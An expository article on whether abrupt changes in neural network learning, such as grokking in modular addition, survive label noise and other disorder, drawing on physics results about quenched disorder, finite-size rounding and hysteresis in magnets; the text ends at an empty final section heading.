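# Do sharp transitions in learned representations survive noise and disorder in training?

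## What is a sharp transition, and in what ways can it be blurred?

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps that lower the network's error on a set of examples, so the network usually improves gradually. Sometimes, however, its internal organisation or its performance on new examples jumps within a short stretch of training, or within a narrow range of some setting such as the amount of data. Researchers often call these jumps phase transitions, the term physicists use for changes such as boiling or the loss of magnetism in hot iron.

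Physicists know that random impurities in a material can make an abrupt phase transition gradual, leave it abrupt, or only change the temperature at which it happens. Training also involves randomness, including mislabelled examples and random starting weights. It is hard to say whether this randomness has the same effects on a network until we define our terms precisely, because people use "sharp" to mean several different things.

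### A sudden jump in modular addition

Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock, so on a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 gives 3. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network to do this addition. They used 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers for training and the other 7,527 for testing. The network answered every training pair correctly by step 1,000. Its accuracy on the test pairs stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps after that, then climbed past 99% at step 33,000.

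Guessing among 97 answers would succeed only about 1% of the time, so the 20% is well above chance, although Manir and Rupa describe it as near chance. A likelier explanation is that this network adds the internal codes of its two inputs, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. About one test pair in five is a training pair with its inputs swapped, and the network can answer those by memorisation alone. On this reading, a network that has not learned the rule would produce the same long plateau.

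Grokking is sudden generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay by dividing the step at which test accuracy passes a threshold by the step at which training accuracy does. In that paper the ratio is roughly 33.

Training reduces the loss, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the right answers. The delay is possible because a lookup table of the 1,882 training answers and the rule of addition both bring the training loss close to zero, but only the rule works on new pairs.

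To see which of the two a network contains, we have to look at its representations, the lists of internal numbers that each input produces. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network that had learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network represented each number *a* by the sine and cosine of *wa*, in effect a position on a circle, for five different frequencies *w*. Later layers combined these into cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every candidate answer *c*. Each cosine is largest when *c* is correct, and the five waves reinforce one another only for that answer.

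The sines and cosines are examples of features, which are properties of the input that a network stores along directions in the space of its internal numbers. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The number of features a network stores can also change abruptly.

Nanda and colleagues also found that measures of the periodic structure improved continuously before test accuracy jumped. Whether a change looks sharp therefore depends partly on the quantity one plots.

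### Order parameters, wells and hysteresis

A phase is a regime in which a system's behaviour stays qualitatively the same. Physicists describe a transition between two phases with two quantities. The order parameter is a measured quantity that is near zero in one phase and clearly non-zero in the other. The control parameter is the quantity they vary to move the system between phases. For iron, these could be magnetisation and temperature. For a network, the order parameter could be the share of features it represents, and the control parameter could be its width, the strength of a penalty on its weights, or the amount of training data. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses the amount of training data.

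*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the variation in the representations concentrates in a few directions, and uses this as the order parameter for grokking. It rejects test accuracy as an order parameter because accuracy measures only the output, not the internal geometry that reorganises.

At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at ordinary pressure, for example, its density drops by a factor of more than 1,000. At a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump, but its curve has a kink or another singularity. The magnetisation of iron, for example, shrinks to exactly zero as the metal warms to a critical temperature, and stays zero above it. At a crossover, the curve may be steep, but it remains smooth however large the system becomes.

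One formula covers both kinds of transition. Vojta (2013), in *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems*, gives the standard expression, due to the physicist Lev Landau, for the free energy of a magnet with magnetisation *m*:

f(m) = −hm + rm² + um⁴

Here *h* is an external magnetic field, *r* depends on temperature and *u* is a positive constant. The free energy combines energy with the number of ways the atoms can produce a given *m*, and the equilibrium state is the value of *m* that minimises it. With no field and positive *r*, the curve has a single well at *m* = 0. When *r* turns negative, the well splits in two, at *m* = ±√(−r/2u). The magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, so this transition is continuous.

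A transition also occurs when *r* is held negative and the field *h* is varied. With *r* = −2 and *u* = 1, the wells lie at −1 and +1 and are equally deep when *h* = 0. A slightly positive field makes the right-hand well deeper, so the best state jumps from about −1 to about +1. This is a first-order transition. The left-hand well remains until *h* reaches about 1.54, so a magnet that starts in it can stay there until then. Such a state is metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but is not the best state. If the field is lowered again, the right-hand well remains until *h* reaches about −1.54. Between these two values, the magnetisation depends on which direction the field came from, an effect called hysteresis.

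The same picture applies to at least one simple learning problem. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, describes a "student" network whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and which learns from the answers of a "teacher" of the same design. The order parameter is the overlap *R* between their weights, which is 0 for unrelated networks and 1 for a perfect copy. With a lot of noise in training, the free energy is

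f(R) = αε(R) − TS(R)

where *α* is the number of examples per weight, *ε(R)* = arccos(*R*)/π is the error rate on new inputs, *T* is the noise level, and *S(R)* is an entropy that counts how many weight settings have overlap *R*. More examples make errors more costly. The entropy pulls the other way, since imperfect copies vastly outnumber the one perfect copy.

Only the ratio *α/T* matters. The best state is an imperfect student below 1.69 and the perfect copy above it, but the imperfect state remains metastable up to 2.08. The formula implies that the imperfect student is wrong on about 30% of new inputs at 1.69 and still on about 19% at 2.08, where the metastable state disappears and the error drops to zero.

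### Jumps in time and jumps in a control parameter

The grokking curve of Manir and Rupa has training steps on its horizontal axis, while Kinzel's has the amount of data. Training time is not a control parameter in the physicist's sense, although *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that training time, learning rate or model scale could each take the place of temperature when the language of physics was applied to neural networks. Water held at a constant −5°C may stay liquid for an hour and then freeze in seconds. The time at which it freezes shows how long the metastable liquid lasted, but is little help in locating the freezing point.

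A sharp transition can mean that a quantity jumps at some step of a single run while every setting stays the same, or that the final state jumps across many runs with different amounts of data, widths or penalties. Kinzel's student shows that the first can happen without the second. At *α/T* = 1.9, it could stay in the imperfect state for a long time and then suddenly reach the perfect copy, although the best state does not jump at 1.9. "Final state" is also slightly ambiguous here, because the best state changes at 1.69 but the state that training reaches may not change until 2.08.

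In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied both kinds of jump in a network that compresses six features into two dimensions. For the second kind, they used the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights that the data imply. Between 600 and 700 training examples, most of the probability moved from a pentagon of five features to a hexagon of six. Their ordinary training runs also jumped between arrangements, but never from the pentagon to the hexagon. They conjecture that jumps during training generally have a counterpart in the posterior, but stress that either kind can occur without the other. A wide gap or a high barrier between two arrangements can keep training from following the best state.

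### Why finite systems are always slightly rounded

Strictly speaking, no finite magnet has a phase transition. As Kadanoff (2010) explains in *Theories of Matter*, a magnet's free energy comes from a sum with one term for every possible arrangement of its atoms. Each term varies smoothly with temperature and field, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so a true jump or kink can appear only when the number of terms is infinite. A piece of iron has so many atoms that its transition looks perfectly sharp, but the smoothing can be visible in a network with a few hundred units.

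For first-order transitions the amount of rounding is known precisely. Borgs and Kotecký, in *Surface Induced Finite Size Effects for First Order Phase Transitions*, proved a formula for a class of magnetic models at low temperature. If the two phases have magnetisations +*m₀* and −*m₀*, then in a block of *N* atoms the average magnetisation is approximately

m(h) ≈ m₀ tanh[m₀N(h − h_N)]

This is an S-shaped curve whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. Its midpoint *h_N* can also differ from the true transition point because the surface favours one of the phases. This displacement is typically inversely proportional to the block's side length. For a cube with ten atoms along each side, the width is of order 1/1,000 and the displacement of order 1/10. A small system's transition can therefore look very sharp even when it is clearly displaced from the true transition point.

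The counterpart of *N* in a neural network is less obvious. Kinzel increases the number of inputs while holding the number of examples per weight constant. Bi and colleagues keep the network the same and enlarge the clock. In either case, the evidence has to come from several sizes, because a steep curve at a single size could be a rounded transition, which would keep sharpening as the system grew, or a crossover, which would stop sharpening.

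### Where the randomness comes from

Quenched disorder is randomness that stays the same throughout an experiment, such as the positions of impurities in a crystal. Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, treats the data of a learning problem as quenched disorder. Wrong labels count as quenched disorder because they do not change from step to step, although physicists and machine-learning researchers both call them label noise. Differences in how often features occur also count.

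The starting weights are also random and fixed before training, but they only determine where the descent begins, whereas labels and feature frequencies change the loss itself, meaning the shape and depth of its wells. Manir and Rupa's experiments isolate the effect of the starting weights fairly well. Every run used the same training pairs, all of them at every step, so the runs differed mainly in the seed, which sets the random starting weights. Of five runs of the two-layer network, four passed 99% test accuracy, at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000, and the fifth did not pass it within 400,000 steps.

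Most training estimates the direction of descent at each step from a small random batch rather than the full dataset, and the resulting error, which differs each time, is called gradient noise. The noise resembles heat more than impurities because it jostles the weights and can push them out of a metastable state. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) derives an effective temperature equal to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the temperature. The analogy has limits, since a network in training is not in equilibrium. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) uses an effective temperature to measure the strength of the noise but leaves open whether it is a temperature in the thermodynamic sense.

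Regularization changes the energy that training minimises and is not noise, although it is often listed with these. Weight decay, its most common form, adds a deterministic penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. Much like the field *h* in a magnet, this penalty can make one well deeper than another or remove a well altogether, so its strength is a control parameter. If a jump disappears when the penalty is large, the reason may be that the second state no longer exists.

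### What can happen to a jump

There are five effects to keep apart:

- **Shift:** the jump remains but moves to another value of the control parameter, for example to a larger amount of data.
- **Rounding:** disorder or finite size replaces the collective jump with a change that has no jump. Theorems in physics establish when disorder must do this.
- **Smearing:** parts of the system switch separately at different points, so the total changes over a range. Vojta and Sknepnek (2004), in *Critical points and quenched disorder*, point out that the system as a whole then has no single transition point.
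- **Random timing:** each run jumps, but at a training step that varies with the seed or the gradient noise.
- **Blurring in the average only:** each run or sample jumps at a different point, and the average over them is a smooth curve that none of them follows.

A smooth average can result from several of these kinds of blurring, including rounding by finite size. The S-shaped curve of Borgs and Kotecký, for example, is an average. At its midpoint the mean magnetisation is zero, but a small magnet at that field spends most of its time near +*m₀* or −*m₀* and very little in between. Telling a jump from a gradual change requires the individual values, which form two clusters if there is a jump and a single moving cluster if the change is gradual.

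Mézard explains that many bulk properties of disordered materials are self-averaging, meaning that they are nearly the same in almost every large sample, with differences that typically shrink as 1/√*N*. If the position of a jump is self-averaging, blurring in the average should fade as the system grows. Otherwise, even very large systems with the same statistical properties can jump in different places.

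## How does disorder blur transitions in physics?

Quenched disorder can remove a jump altogether or leave it in place until the disorder passes a threshold. In many cases, physicists can prove which will happen. The outcome depends mainly on the number of spatial dimensions and the quantity the disorder acts on.

Vojta distinguishes two main types of disorder in a magnet. A random field pushes each atom separately towards "up" or "down", so it acts directly on the magnetisation. Random bonds vary the strength of the interaction between neighbouring atoms from place to place, which changes how readily each region becomes magnetic but favours neither direction. Random fields generally have the larger effect.

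### The Imry–Ma argument

In 1975 Imry and Ma found a simple way to estimate whether a magnet can stay ordered in a random field. Their argument is easiest to follow in the Ising model, a grid of atoms that each point up or down. Two neighbours have energy −*J* if they point the same way and +*J* if they point opposite ways, so at low temperature nearly all the atoms align.

Now suppose that an independent random field acts on each atom, with typical strength *h* and zero average. All the atoms initially point up, and we turn over a block of side *L* in *d* dimensions. The random fields on the block's *L^d* atoms mostly cancel. A sum of *N* independent terms with zero average is typically about √*N* times the size of one term, so the total field on the block is about *hL*^(*d*/2). This total points down in half of all blocks, and turning one of those over lowers the random-field energy by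 an amount of that order.

Turning the block over also has a cost, because the atoms on its surface now disagree with their neighbours outside. The surface contains about *L*^(*d*−1) atoms, so the cost is about *JL*^(*d*−1). Leaving out constant factors, the comparison is

gain / cost ≈ (h/J) L^(1 − d/2)

For a random field one-tenth as strong as the coupling between neighbours, the ratio is:

| Dimensions | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 10,000 |
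|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In one dimension, where a pure Ising magnet orders only at absolute zero, the ratio of gain to cost grows with the size of the block. A random field of any strength therefore flips blocks longer than about (*J/h*)² atoms, and the ordered state breaks up into domains that follow the local field. If a uniform field then passes through zero, the domains flip a few at a time and the magnetisation no longer jumps. In three dimensions the ratio shrinks as blocks get larger, so a weak random field should leave the order nearly intact. Two dimensions is the borderline case, since gain and cost both grow in proportion to *L*.

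The borderline dimension is higher for magnets with a continuous symmetry, such as the Heisenberg model, in which atoms can point in any direction. Their direction can turn gradually over a distance *L* instead of flipping at a surface. Neighbouring atoms then differ by an angle of order 1/*L*, which raises the energy by order 1/*L*² per pair, or *L*^(*d*−2) for the whole block. Disorder can lower the energy by order *L*^(*d*/2), which grows faster with *L* than this increase in fewer than four dimensions.

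Both versions compare a block's volume with the energy needed to separate it from its surroundings. In an all-to-all model, every unit interacts with every other, so blocks have no surfaces and this comparison can't be made.

For about a decade physicists disagreed over whether the estimate was right. *Lower Critical Dimension of the Random-Field Ising Model* (Imbrie, 1984) describes two gaps in it. Imry and Ma considered one block at a time, but the number of possible block shapes grows exponentially with surface area, so one of them might be worth turning over even if each is very unlikely to be. They also treated the inside of a block as uniformly ordered, although it could contain smaller reversed blocks, which could contain still smaller ones. A rival calculation put the borderline at three dimensions, which would have meant that three-dimensional magnets lose their order too.

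Other physicists had closed the first gap by treating similar shapes together. Imbrie closed the second with an exact formula for the lowest energy, which holds whether or not the magnet is ordered. He proved that at absolute zero a three-dimensional Ising magnet stays ordered in a weak random field. The probability that a given atom points the wrong way is at most exp(−*C/h*²), where *C* is a constant, so the probability is tiny when *h* is small. A strong enough random field destroys the order. Bricmont and Kupiainen later extended the proof to low temperatures above zero.

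### What Aizenman and Wehr proved

The two-dimensional case needed a different proof, which Aizenman and Wehr (1990) gave in *Rounding Effects of Quenched Randomness on First-Order Phase Transitions*. They showed that in one or two dimensions, independent disorder of any strength removes every first-order jump in the quantity it acts on. For jumps that involve a continuous symmetry, the result also holds in three and four dimensions if the random fields are equally likely to point in every direction.

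The proof also shows why disorder removes the jump in two dimensions, the borderline case. Suppose that a jump of size *M* survives. Let *G* be the part of the free-energy difference between the "up" and "down" states that comes from the random fields in a block of *L*² atoms. Changing the field at any one atom changes *G* by an average amount proportional to *M*. *G* therefore behaves like a sum of *L*² random terms, and its distribution is approximately normal, with a width proportional to *ML*.

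However, the block's boundary limits how much the two states can differ, so *G* can never exceed a fixed multiple of *L*. Under a normal distribution, *G* would always have some probability, perhaps very small, of exceeding any given multiple of the distribution's width. These two statements contradict each other unless *M* is zero. At the borderline, then, rare large fluctuations of the random field are enough to break up the order, even though typical ones are too weak.

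The theorem covers only the quantity that the disorder acts on. Aizenman, Greenblatt and Lebowitz (2011) extended it to quantum systems, including those at absolute zero, in *Proof of Rounding by Quenched Disorder of First Order Transitions*. They illustrated this limit with a two-dimensional quantum magnet, which loses its magnetisation if the random field points along the direction of magnetisation but can keep it if the only randomness is in a field at right angles to that direction.

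### Disorder in the bonds

Impurities in real materials often change the strength of bonds without favouring any direction. The standard model for studying this is the Potts model, in which each atom is in one of *q* states and neighbours have lower energy when their states match. In two dimensions, the model without impurities has a first-order transition when *q* is greater than four. At the transition temperature, an ordered phase, in which most atoms share one state, coexists with a mixed phase, in which no state dominates. The energies of the two phases differ by a fixed amount, the latent heat.

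Random bonds favour one phase over the other in each region, although they favour none of the *q* states. More neighbours match in the ordered phase, so strong bonds lower its energy more. Regions with many strong bonds therefore tend to be ordered, while those with many weak bonds tend to be mixed. Random bonds thus act like a random field on the choice between phases.

*Quenched Randomness at First-Order Transitions* (Cardy, 1998) traces the study of this effect to Imry and Wortis. In 1989 Hui and Berker found that any amount of bond disorder removes the latent heat in two dimensions. They used the renormalization group, a method for calculating how a system's effective parameters change when it is viewed at larger scales. Their argument was not rigorous, but Aizenman and Wehr's theorem gives the same result.

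Cardy and Jacobsen mapped the boundary between the ordered and mixed phases onto the boundary between up and down regions in a random-field Ising magnet. The energy has the same form in both cases: the surface tension times the boundary's area, plus a contribution from the impurities on each side. The surface tension corresponds to *J*, the latent heat times the local impurity concentration corresponds to the random field, and the distance from the transition temperature corresponds to a uniform field. The latent heat therefore survives under the same conditions as the magnetisation of the random-field magnet. The mapping becomes exact only for very strong first-order transitions, such as those of Potts models with many states.

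Disorder can remove the jump at a transition without removing the transition itself. In the two-dimensional Potts model, a phase transition "persists, but ceases to be first order", according to *Rounding of first-order phase transitions in systems with quenched disorder* (1989), the short paper that first announced the theorem. In *Critical Behavior of Random Bond Potts Models*, Cardy and Jacobsen calculated the properties of long strips of the eight-state model with random bonds. The distance over which atoms influence one another appeared to grow without limit at the transition, which is typical of a continuous transition and rules out a mere crossover.

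Above two dimensions, weak bond disorder leaves the jump in place. The latent heat reaches zero only at a threshold strength of disorder, beyond which the transition is continuous. Fernandez, Gordillo-Guerrero and colleagues (2012), in *Numerical test of the Cardy-Jacobsen conjecture in the site-diluted Potts model*, located this threshold by removing atoms at random from three-dimensional Potts models. The jump disappeared when about 10% of the atoms were missing in the eight-state model and about 5% in the four-state model. These amounts are fairly small, given that both transitions are strongly first-order in the pure model. It had been hard to demonstrate that the jump survives over any range of disorder.

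Their results near the threshold also agreed with Cardy's translation, in which the latent heat should vanish as a power of the remaining distance to the threshold, with the same exponent as the magnetisation of the random-field magnet. That exponent is only about 0.01, so in a very large system the latent heat should drop steeply at the threshold instead of declining gradually.

### Continuous transitions and the Harris criterion

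A continuous transition has a kink instead of a jump, but disorder could still smooth the kink into a curve. The physicist Harris derived a test for when weak bond disorder is harmless. Vojta's *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and nonequilibrium phase transitions* explains the test by dividing the material into blocks.

Let *r* be the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature. The correlation length *ξ* is the distance over which the directions of atoms influence one another, and it grows near the transition as

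ξ ∝ r^(−ν)

where *ν* is a number that depends on the type of magnet. Divide the material into blocks of side *ξ*. Each block has its own local critical temperature, which depends on the average of the disorder inside it. Because a block contains about *ξ^d* atoms, this average varies between blocks by about *ξ*^(−*d*/2), which is proportional to *r*^(*dν*/2).

If these variations shrink more slowly than *r* as the transition approaches, some blocks will already have passed their local critical temperatures while others have not. The disorder is harmless only if the variations shrink at least as fast as *r*, which requires

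ν ≥ 2/d

In three dimensions, the minimum *ν* is about 0.667. The Heisenberg magnet has *ν* ≈ 0.698 and meets the criterion, so weak disorder has no effect on its critical behaviour. The Ising magnet fails the criterion, with *ν* ≈ 0.627. Removing random atoms from it changes *ν* to about 0.684, which meets the criterion, and the magnet still has a sharp transition at a single temperature.

Such changes can be very hard to see when the disorder is weak. By the formulas above, the ratio of the variation between blocks to *r* is proportional to *r*^(*dν*/2 − 1). As *r* falls from 1 to one-millionth, this ratio only halves in the Heisenberg magnet and slightly more than doubles in the Ising magnet.

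The criterion also bears on how much samples differ at the critical point. The Heisenberg magnet's bulk properties are self-averaging there, meaning that relative differences between samples shrink toward zero as the samples grow. In the Ising magnet with missing atoms, these differences level off at a fixed nonzero size.

### When regions switch separately

Harris considered only the average disorder in each block. An infinite material also contains rare regions with no impurities. If one atom in ten is missing, a given cube of 3 × 3 × 3 atoms has about a 6% chance of being intact, and a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 has about a 1 in 10⁴⁶ chance. Missing atoms lower a magnet's critical temperature, so as the magnet cools, the intact regions develop local order before the rest of the material.

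According to Vojta and Sknepnek, physicists came to realise that transitions usually stay sharp when the disorder consists of point-like impurities such as missing atoms, having once thought that disorder would smear every critical point. An intact region in such a material is finite, so it cannot have a true phase transition by itself. Its atoms point the same way for a while, but heat eventually turns the whole region over, so its magnetisation averages to zero over time. Lasting magnetisation can arise only collectively, across the entire material, at a single temperature. Between the critical temperature of the impure magnet and the higher one of the pure magnet, the rare intact regions affect equilibrium properties so weakly that Vojta knew of no experiment that had detected the effect. They do slow the magnet's response considerably, because a large region takes a very long time to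 turn over.

Smearing requires regions that can order permanently, independently of the rest of the material. Vojta and Sknepnek's example is a three-dimensional Ising magnet in which weak bonds fill entire planes. The slabs between these planes have finite thickness but extend indefinitely in the other two directions. A two-dimensional Ising magnet can order, so each slab can acquire a lasting magnetisation at its own temperature. As the material cools, the thickest slabs order first, and because they are rare, the total magnetisation starts exponentially small. It then grows over a range of temperatures, while magnetised slabs coexist with unmagnetised material around them. The correlation length of the whole material stays finite throughout.

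Vojta turns this into a general rule. Every kind of order has a lower critical dimension, at or below which it cannot exist at non-zero temperature. This dimension is one for Ising magnets and two for Heisenberg magnets. The rule compares it with the number of directions in which a rare region extends indefinitely. If that number is higher, the transition is smeared. If it is lower, as with missing atoms, the transition remains sharp and ordinary. If the two are equal, as in an Ising magnet with line defects, the transition is still sharp but follows unusual scaling laws. *Disorder in quantum many-body systems* (2018) combines this rule with the Harris criterion, which subdivides the sharp cases but not the smeared one.

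Disorder that repeats along lines or planes has a stronger effect than disorder that varies in every direction, even though it is less random, because a fluctuation that extends across the material is harder to average out. Vojta expects the rule to hold for continuous transitions with short-range interactions. Long-range interactions can link the rare regions and may smear a transition even when no region could order alone.

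### Why small systems can mislead

The proofs about jumps apply to infinitely large systems. In *Softening of Phase Transition in 2D Potts Model Under Quenched Bond Randomness*, Yaşar, Gündüç and Çelik studied the effect of disorder in finite systems. They simulated the eight-state Potts model on square grids with 32, 64 and 128 atoms per side. They made half of the bonds weak, on average, and the rest strong, and varied the ratio between the two strengths. For each setting, they combined the results of 20 random arrangements of the bonds.

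They recorded how often each energy value occurred near the transition temperature, where two peaks indicate a first-order transition and a single peak indicates a continuous one. On the 64 × 64 grid, the two peaks were still present when the weak bonds were half as strong as the strong ones, but they merged when the ratio fell to 0.46. Alone, these results might suggest that the jump survives moderate disorder and ends at a threshold, as it does in three dimensions.

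That conclusion would be wrong, because in two dimensions any amount of bond disorder removes the jump. At a ratio of 0.53, the transition looked first-order on the 64 × 64 grid but continuous on the 128 × 128 grid, even though the disorder was equally strong in both. Twenty arrangements is a small sample, but the change is in the direction the theorem requires. A jump that survives a certain amount of disorder in a small experiment may still disappear in a larger one.

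The necessary size can be enormous. Cardy and Jacobsen estimated how the effective disorder *w* grows as one looks at a two-dimensional system on larger scales. If ℓ is the logarithm of the scale, then for weak disorder

dw/dℓ = Aw³

where *A* is a constant. Solving this equation shows that the disorder becomes strong only at a length of about exp(1/(2*Aw*²)). Halving the initial disorder therefore quadruples the exponent. If the rounding is visible at a length of 100 atoms for one strength of disorder, then at half that strength it would become visible only at about 100 million. Cardy's later talk gives a third power in place of the square for the random-field magnet, which would make the length grow even faster.

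Mathematicians have also put limits on how slowly the rounding can set in. Dario, Harel and Peled (2021), in *Quantitative Disorder Effects in Low-Dimensional Spin Systems*, asked how much the state imposed at the edge of a block can influence the average inside it. In a system that still had a jump, this influence would remain large however big the block was. For a broad class of two-dimensional systems with a random field, they proved that it decreases at least as fast as

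1/(ln ln L)^(1/4)

This bound falls by only about 7% between *L* = 1,000 and *L* = 1,000,000. The true decrease may be much faster, and is known to be exponential in the two-dimensional random-field Ising model. But for most other models, the theorem gives little assurance that rounding will be visible at any practical size.

Small systems can also be misleading in three dimensions, where the threshold is real. For the four-state Potts model, Fernandez and colleagues obtained a threshold of about 7.5% missing atoms when they compared grids with 16 and 24 atoms per side, but 5% with grids of 64 and 128 atoms per side. On small grids, the latent heat also declined gradually as they removed atoms, as if the impurities only weakened the jump, and the steep drop at the threshold appeared only as the grids grew.

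## Do neural networks meet the conditions of these physical results?

The theorems about rounding in low dimensions do not apply directly to most neural networks, because they depend on the energy needed to create a boundary around a block of atoms. In a densely connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so no two units are closer together than any others, and a group of units has no boundary distinct from its interior. Networks for images often connect only nearby positions, but the features at each position usually mix densely. Aizenman and Wehr's theorem also assumes equilibrium, which a network in training often lacks.

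An all-to-all model is a closer match, and its energy balance is different. Suppose that each of *N* atoms interacts with every other with strength *J/N*, that all of them point up, and that we flip *n* of them. Each flipped atom now points opposite to *N* − *n* others, so the interaction energy rises by 2*Jn*(1 − *n/N*), or about 2*Jn* for a small group. Because the group does not have to be compact, we can choose the atoms whose random fields point down most strongly, and the energy these fields release is then also proportional to *n*. Whether the flip lowers the total energy therefore depends mainly on the strength of the random fields relative to *J*, rather than on the size of the group.

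### A magnet in which every atom affects every other

The simplest version is the random-field Ising magnet at absolute zero, which Sethna, Dahmen and colleagues, in *Hysteresis and hierarchies*, solved exactly for all-to-all coupling. Let *M* be the average magnetisation, from −1 (all down) to +1 (all up), and *H* a uniform external field. Each atom also has its own random field *f*, which comes from a normal distribution with average zero and standard deviation *R*. The total field on an atom is *JM* + *H* + *f*, and the atom points whichever way this total points. The share of atoms pointing up minus the share pointing down is therefore

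M = erf((JM + H)/(R√2))

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. *M* appears on both sides because the atoms respond to a magnetisation that they themselves produce.

To see when this feedback causes a jump, start with every atom down and raise *H* slowly. When one atom turns up, *M* rises by 2/*N* and the field on every other atom rises by 2*J/N*. That is enough to turn over any atom that was within 2*J/N* of its own threshold. On average there are 2*Jρ* such atoms, where *ρ* is the probability density of the random fields at the value now being crossed. If 2*Jρ* is below 1, each chain of flips dies out. Once it reaches 1, a single flip can set off an avalanche that takes in a finite share of the whole magnet. A normal distribution has its highest density, 1/(*R*√(2π)), at the centre, so a jump is possible only if

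R < √(2/π) J ≈ 0.80J

Solving the equation for several strengths of disorder gives:

| Disorder *R* | Flips triggered per flip at the centre, 2*Jρ*(0) | Field *H* at the jump | *M* before | *M* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4*J* | 1.99 | 0.29*J* | −0.76 | +1.00 |
| 0.6*J* | 1.33 | 0.10*J* | −0.55 | +0.90 |
| 0.75*J* | 1.06 | 0.01*J* | −0.28 | +0.53 |
| *J* | 0.80 | no jump | – | – |

At *R* = 0.6*J*, the share of atoms pointing up jumps from about 23% to about 95% at a single value of the field. At *R* = *J*, the curve is smooth but still steep. As *H* rises from −0.1*J* to +0.1*J*, the magnetisation rises from −0.34 to +0.34, whereas without coupling it would rise only from −0.08 to +0.08. Someone with a few noisy measurements could easily mistake this smooth rise for a jump.

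By symmetry, the best state changes at *H* = 0, where its magnetisation switches from −0.84 to +0.84, but the magnet does not jump until *H* = 0.10*J*. It overshoots because at absolute zero it has no heat to carry it out of a metastable state. Sabhapandit points out in *Hysteresis and Avalanches in the Random Field Ising Model* that the result depends on the order of two limits. Hysteresis occurs if the temperature goes to zero first and the field then changes slowly, but it disappears if the field changes infinitely slowly at a temperature above zero, because the magnet then stays in equilibrium. Training with little gradient noise seems closer to the first case, since gradient descent moves downhill from wherever the network is and does not search for the best state.

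Hysteresis is less useful as a sign of a jump than this model suggests. In the model, both disappear at the same strength of disorder, but Dahmen and Sethna, in *Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling*, attribute this to the atoms having only two states. When they let each atom's state vary continuously, as a network's weights do, hysteresis remained at every strength of disorder, including strengths at which the curve was smooth.

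The threshold also exists without all-to-all coupling. In three-dimensional simulations with 60 atoms per side, Sethna and colleagues found a threshold of about 2.21 times the strength of one bond. Each atom has six bonds, so this is about 0.37 of an atom's total coupling, less than half the all-to-all value. Dahmen and Sethna also describe measurements on a gadolinium film 60 nanometres thick. Heating the film before measuring it to improve its crystal order, which presumably reduced the disorder, changed its response from a smooth loop to one with a large jump.

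### What could play these parts in a network?

If each atom stands for a feature, and "up" means that the network represents it, then *M* corresponds to the share of features represented. *H* could be the amount of data, or anything else that makes every feature more worth representing. Stronger weight decay would lower *H*. *R* would be the spread in the features' own thresholds, which could differ because some features are rarer or because wrong labels obscure some more than others. *J* would measure how much learning one feature helps the network learn the next. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues suggests one source of this coupling, because its five waves clearly single out the right answer only when combined.

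If this picture holds, a jump should survive when coupling is strong and disorder weak, and disappear when disorder is strong. This differs from the two-dimensional prediction that any disorder removes the jump in a large enough system. But Sethna and colleagues did not derive their model from the loss of a neural network, so 0.80 is not a prediction for one. The analogy could fail in several places.

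The most serious problem is the sign of *J*. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, so representing one can make the next harder to represent. With a negative *J*, each flip makes further flips less likely, and the curve becomes flatter than it would be with no coupling. A real network probably has couplings of both signs, and they change as it trains.

It is also hard to change *R* alone. Wrong labels could widen the spread of thresholds, but they also weaken the evidence for every feature, which amounts to lowering *H*. So if adding wrong labels delays a jump, the delay may have little to do with rounding.

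The avalanche condition depends on how densely the thresholds cluster at one point, so the standard deviation can be a misleading measure of disorder. For example, if 90% of features have thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.3*J*, and the other 10% have the same average but a standard deviation of 5*J*, the overall standard deviation is about 1.6*J*, twice the limit for a normal distribution. But 2*Jρ* is about 2.4 at the centre, so most of the features can still switch together while the rest switch separately.

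Finally, the effect of disorder differs between all-to-all models. *Switching from a continuous to discontinuous phase transition under the quenched disorder* (Nowak and Sznajd-Weron, 2021) models a population of voters in which anyone can influence anyone else. A voter consults a few others at random and reacts only if they all agree. A conformist adopts their opinion, and an anticonformist who already holds that opinion switches to another. In one version, every voter decides afresh each time whether to conform. In the version with quenched disorder, a fixed share of voters are permanent anticonformists. With three or more possible opinions, the calculated transition to a dominant opinion was continuous when voters decided afresh but had a jump when the anticonformists were permanent. Simulations with 500,000 voters agreed with the calculation.

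This is the reverse of the usual effect, and Nowak and Sznajd-Weron say they have no intuitive explanation for it. In a related model, where some voters act independently instead of opposing the group, keeping each voter's behaviour fixed removes or rounds the jump. Wrong labels and gradient noise also differ in whether they stay fixed during training, so even at equal strength they could have opposite effects on a transition.

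### Random biases in deep networks

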